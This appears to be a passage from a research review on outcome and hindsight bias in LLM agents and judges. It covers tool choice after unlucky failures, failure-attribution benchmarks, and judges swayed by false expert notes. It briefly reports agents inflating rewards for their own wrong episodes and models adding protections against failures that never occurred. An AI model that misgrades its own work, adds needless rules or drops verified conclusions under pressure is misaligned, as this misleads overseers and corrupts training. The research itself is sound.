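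The next table gives the percentage of choices of the worse tool after an unlucky failure, for the six models with the largest effects.

| Model | Original instructions | Note on judging the decision | One instruction for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
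| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Across all 11 models, the note lowered the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent and the single instruction lowered it to 3.1 per cent, but neither change helped Mistral Large 4. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points under the original instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons. Nakayashiki also warns that the changes might stop an agent from learning from a failure when the tool really has broken. The experiment didn't test this.

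The results don't fully separate misplaced blame from misreading of the lessons. In three published examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error *within* a run, which is sensible, but the model then applied it to the first choice of the next run. In some models, mentioning the worse tool did no harm. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 67 per cent of the lessons it wrote after a failure and still chose the better tool every time.

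A wrong verdict can also enter an agent's memory when the agent grades itself. According to Nakayashiki's summary, Asadolahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that agents without access to correct answers gave inflated rewards to wrong episodes and then reused those episodes. The agents treated them as successes because of their own favourable grades rather than luck.

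### Finding the step that caused a failure

In failure attribution, a judge reads the record of a failed run and names the step or agent that caused the failure. The judge normally knows that the run failed, because the question makes no sense for a successful run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) defines the target as the earliest wrong step that played a decisive part in the failure. It tests judges on two collections of failed runs and supplies the correct final answers for one of them, Who&When.

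Knowing the result helps a judge find where an error occurred. If a team of agents reports a total of 15 and the right total is 17, the judge can look for the step where 2 went missing. CoLFA starts from the final result and traces back through the steps where one agent handed work to another. Luo and colleagues have the judge decide whether a step was wrong from the information available at that step, and use later steps only to decide how much the error mattered. This lets the judge use the result to search for errors while keeping hindsight out of the decision about whether a step was wrong. In their four main comparisons, the method located the decisive step 2 to 3 points more accurately than the best alternative and used at least 66 per cent fewer tokens. The alternatives also analyzed runs already known to have failed, so the comparison doesn't show whether that knowledge introduced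 bias.

The task also doesn't account for bad luck. A judge that must name a step at fault will name one even if the agent made the best choice and the tool failed for an unrelated reason, as in Nakayashiki's unlucky runs. Nakayashiki cites related evidence from *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), in which models revising an agent's software added protections against failures that had never happened. They did this, for example, when an instruction presupposed failures. Researchers could test judges for the same error by including unlucky failures and allowing the answer "no step was wrong".

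Even for ordinary failures, there may be no single right answer against which to measure misplaced blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought caused the failure in each of 289 records. They disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. A judge's answer may therefore be defensible even when it differs from a benchmark's only label. The experts also read the complete record before marking its steps, so hindsight bias may have affected their labels too.

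Some benchmarks avoid human labels by inserting an error at a known step, but this can leave traces that reveal the error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three such benchmarks, one of which also included natural failures. They tested whether a judge could score well without comparing one step with another. In 311 runs of the agent ALFAgent, a simple classifier that read one step at a time and counted its words found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8 per cent of runs.

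The ALFAgent runs contained an even simpler clue. The procedure that inserted the error left the later steps without any written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7 per cent of the time. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with relevant reasoning, which removed the clue but left the error in place.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original runs (%) | Points lost after the change |
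|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7 to 100 | 31 and 36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7 to 100 | 98 and 99 |

Xu and Gao trained each Qwen model twice, so each has two figures for points lost. Before training, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points when the text was added, so training had made it depend on the clue. After the change, the trained judges mostly attributed the failure to steps near the end of the run.

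The other two collections had different weaknesses. In AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3 per cent. The classifier was better on inserted errors (65.7 against 48.1 per cent) but much worse on errors the agents had made themselves (20.0 against 54.5), so the tie depended on the benchmark's mix of the two. In Aegis, the judge has to name all the agents at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent, almost as much as GPT-4.1's 50.0. When the whole list had to be right, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

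### A false report of the result

A judge may also learn about the result from someone else's note, which may be wrong. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can inspect an agent's finished work by running code, opening files or querying a database. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B on five sets of agent tasks with automatic success checks.

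Brown and colleagues had each judge grade each run three times and took the majority verdict. They then had the judge grade the run three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note reversed some of every judge's correct verdicts on every collection of tasks, and up to 40 per cent of them, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred but still graded the run as a failure.

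The note gives a false opinion about the result. The result itself stayed the same and the judge could inspect it, so this isn't outcome bias in the strict sense. An expert's opinion is reasonable evidence for someone who can't check the result, but it should count for little once the judge has seen the 200 rows.

Another model compared each judge's behaviour with and without the note. In 67 per cent of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet and 75 per cent of those by Claude Opus, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The two Claude models reversed somewhat more often when they took more steps to investigate, whereas the two open models reversed less often. Harder runs may both need more investigation and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible.

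In four of the five collections, a note reporting failure reversed more correct verdicts than a note reporting success did. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that its runs often contain passing tests, which may make it harder to persuade a judge that the work failed. In Nakayashiki's experiment, too, an unlucky failure had a much larger effect than a lucky success.

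In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error it found in failed runs. A note stating that a kind of error was present influenced its answers far more than a note asking it to check for one. Confident wording and a more credible source also increased the note's influence.

Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Some of those reversals could be due to chance. If a judge gives the right verdict on a run 80 per cent of the time, its majority over three attempts is right about 90 per cent of the time, so repeating the three attempts without any note would reverse about one in ten correct majorities. That rate is too low to explain reversals of 40 per cent. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals but also discarded cases in which a note had corrected a wrong verdict.

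### When verdicts become training signals

A reward based only on results is noisy, but over many runs the noise averages out. In Nakayashiki's example, the better tool would earn a reward 84 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent, so training would still favour the better tool. An agent that rewrites its instructions after a single unlucky run does not benefit from this averaging.

A judge's systematic errors do not average out. A judge that reads only the reply gives the same reward whether or not the agent checked the customer's eligibility. If training also rewards speed, the agent will learn to skip the check. A judge that blames the last few steps of every failed run, as Xu and Gao's trained judges tended to after the clue disappeared, would teach an agent to change steps that were sound. These experiments didn't train agents on such verdicts, so they don't show how large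 the damage would be.

### Whether vignette scores predict grading errors

If a model's outcome bias on the heart operation predicted how it grades agents, developers could screen judges with a few vignettes. None of the studies discussed here tested this by measuring vignette scores and grading errors in the same models. But Jhang's hindsight experiment and Nakayashiki's had three models in common, which allows a rough comparison. The first column of figures shows how much more foreseeable a model judged an outcome to be when the prompt revealed it but did not tell the model to set it aside.

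| Model | Hindsight shift (points) | Effect of a lesson from an unlucky failure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | about 46 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 9 or −3, depending on the reasoning setting | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | less than 1 | 0.0 |

The model with by far the largest hindsight shift was unaffected by bad luck. Three models are too few to draw a conclusion from, GPT-6.1 Sol may have misunderstood the hindsight question, and choosing a tool after reading a lesson is only indirectly related to grading. Still, the comparison does not support using the hindsight score as a screening test.

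The results for gpt-oss-120b also show why one score is not enough to call a model biased or unbiased. The model showed no outcome bias as a digital twin, and its hindsight bias depended on a single instruction, but as a judge with tools it gave up correct verdicts after reading a false note.

A proper test would give many models two tasks. In the first, they would rate decisions in new vignettes that end well or badly, with the same stated risk. In the second, they would grade the same agent decision after a success and after a failure caused by chance. Researchers would then correlate the two shifts across models. Unreliable measurements weaken such a correlation:

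observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how consistent each score is when researchers repeat the measurement with other items. If the true correlation were 0.8 and both reliabilities were 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. A study needs about 10 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.8, but about 47 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.4.

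A correlation could also arise because more capable models do better on both tasks. The vignette score would have to predict outcome bias in grading better than a general test of ability, and better than a score for an unrelated bias such as anchoring. Stronger evidence would come from reducing a model's shift on the vignettes, through an instruction or further training, and finding that its shift when grading agents also falls.
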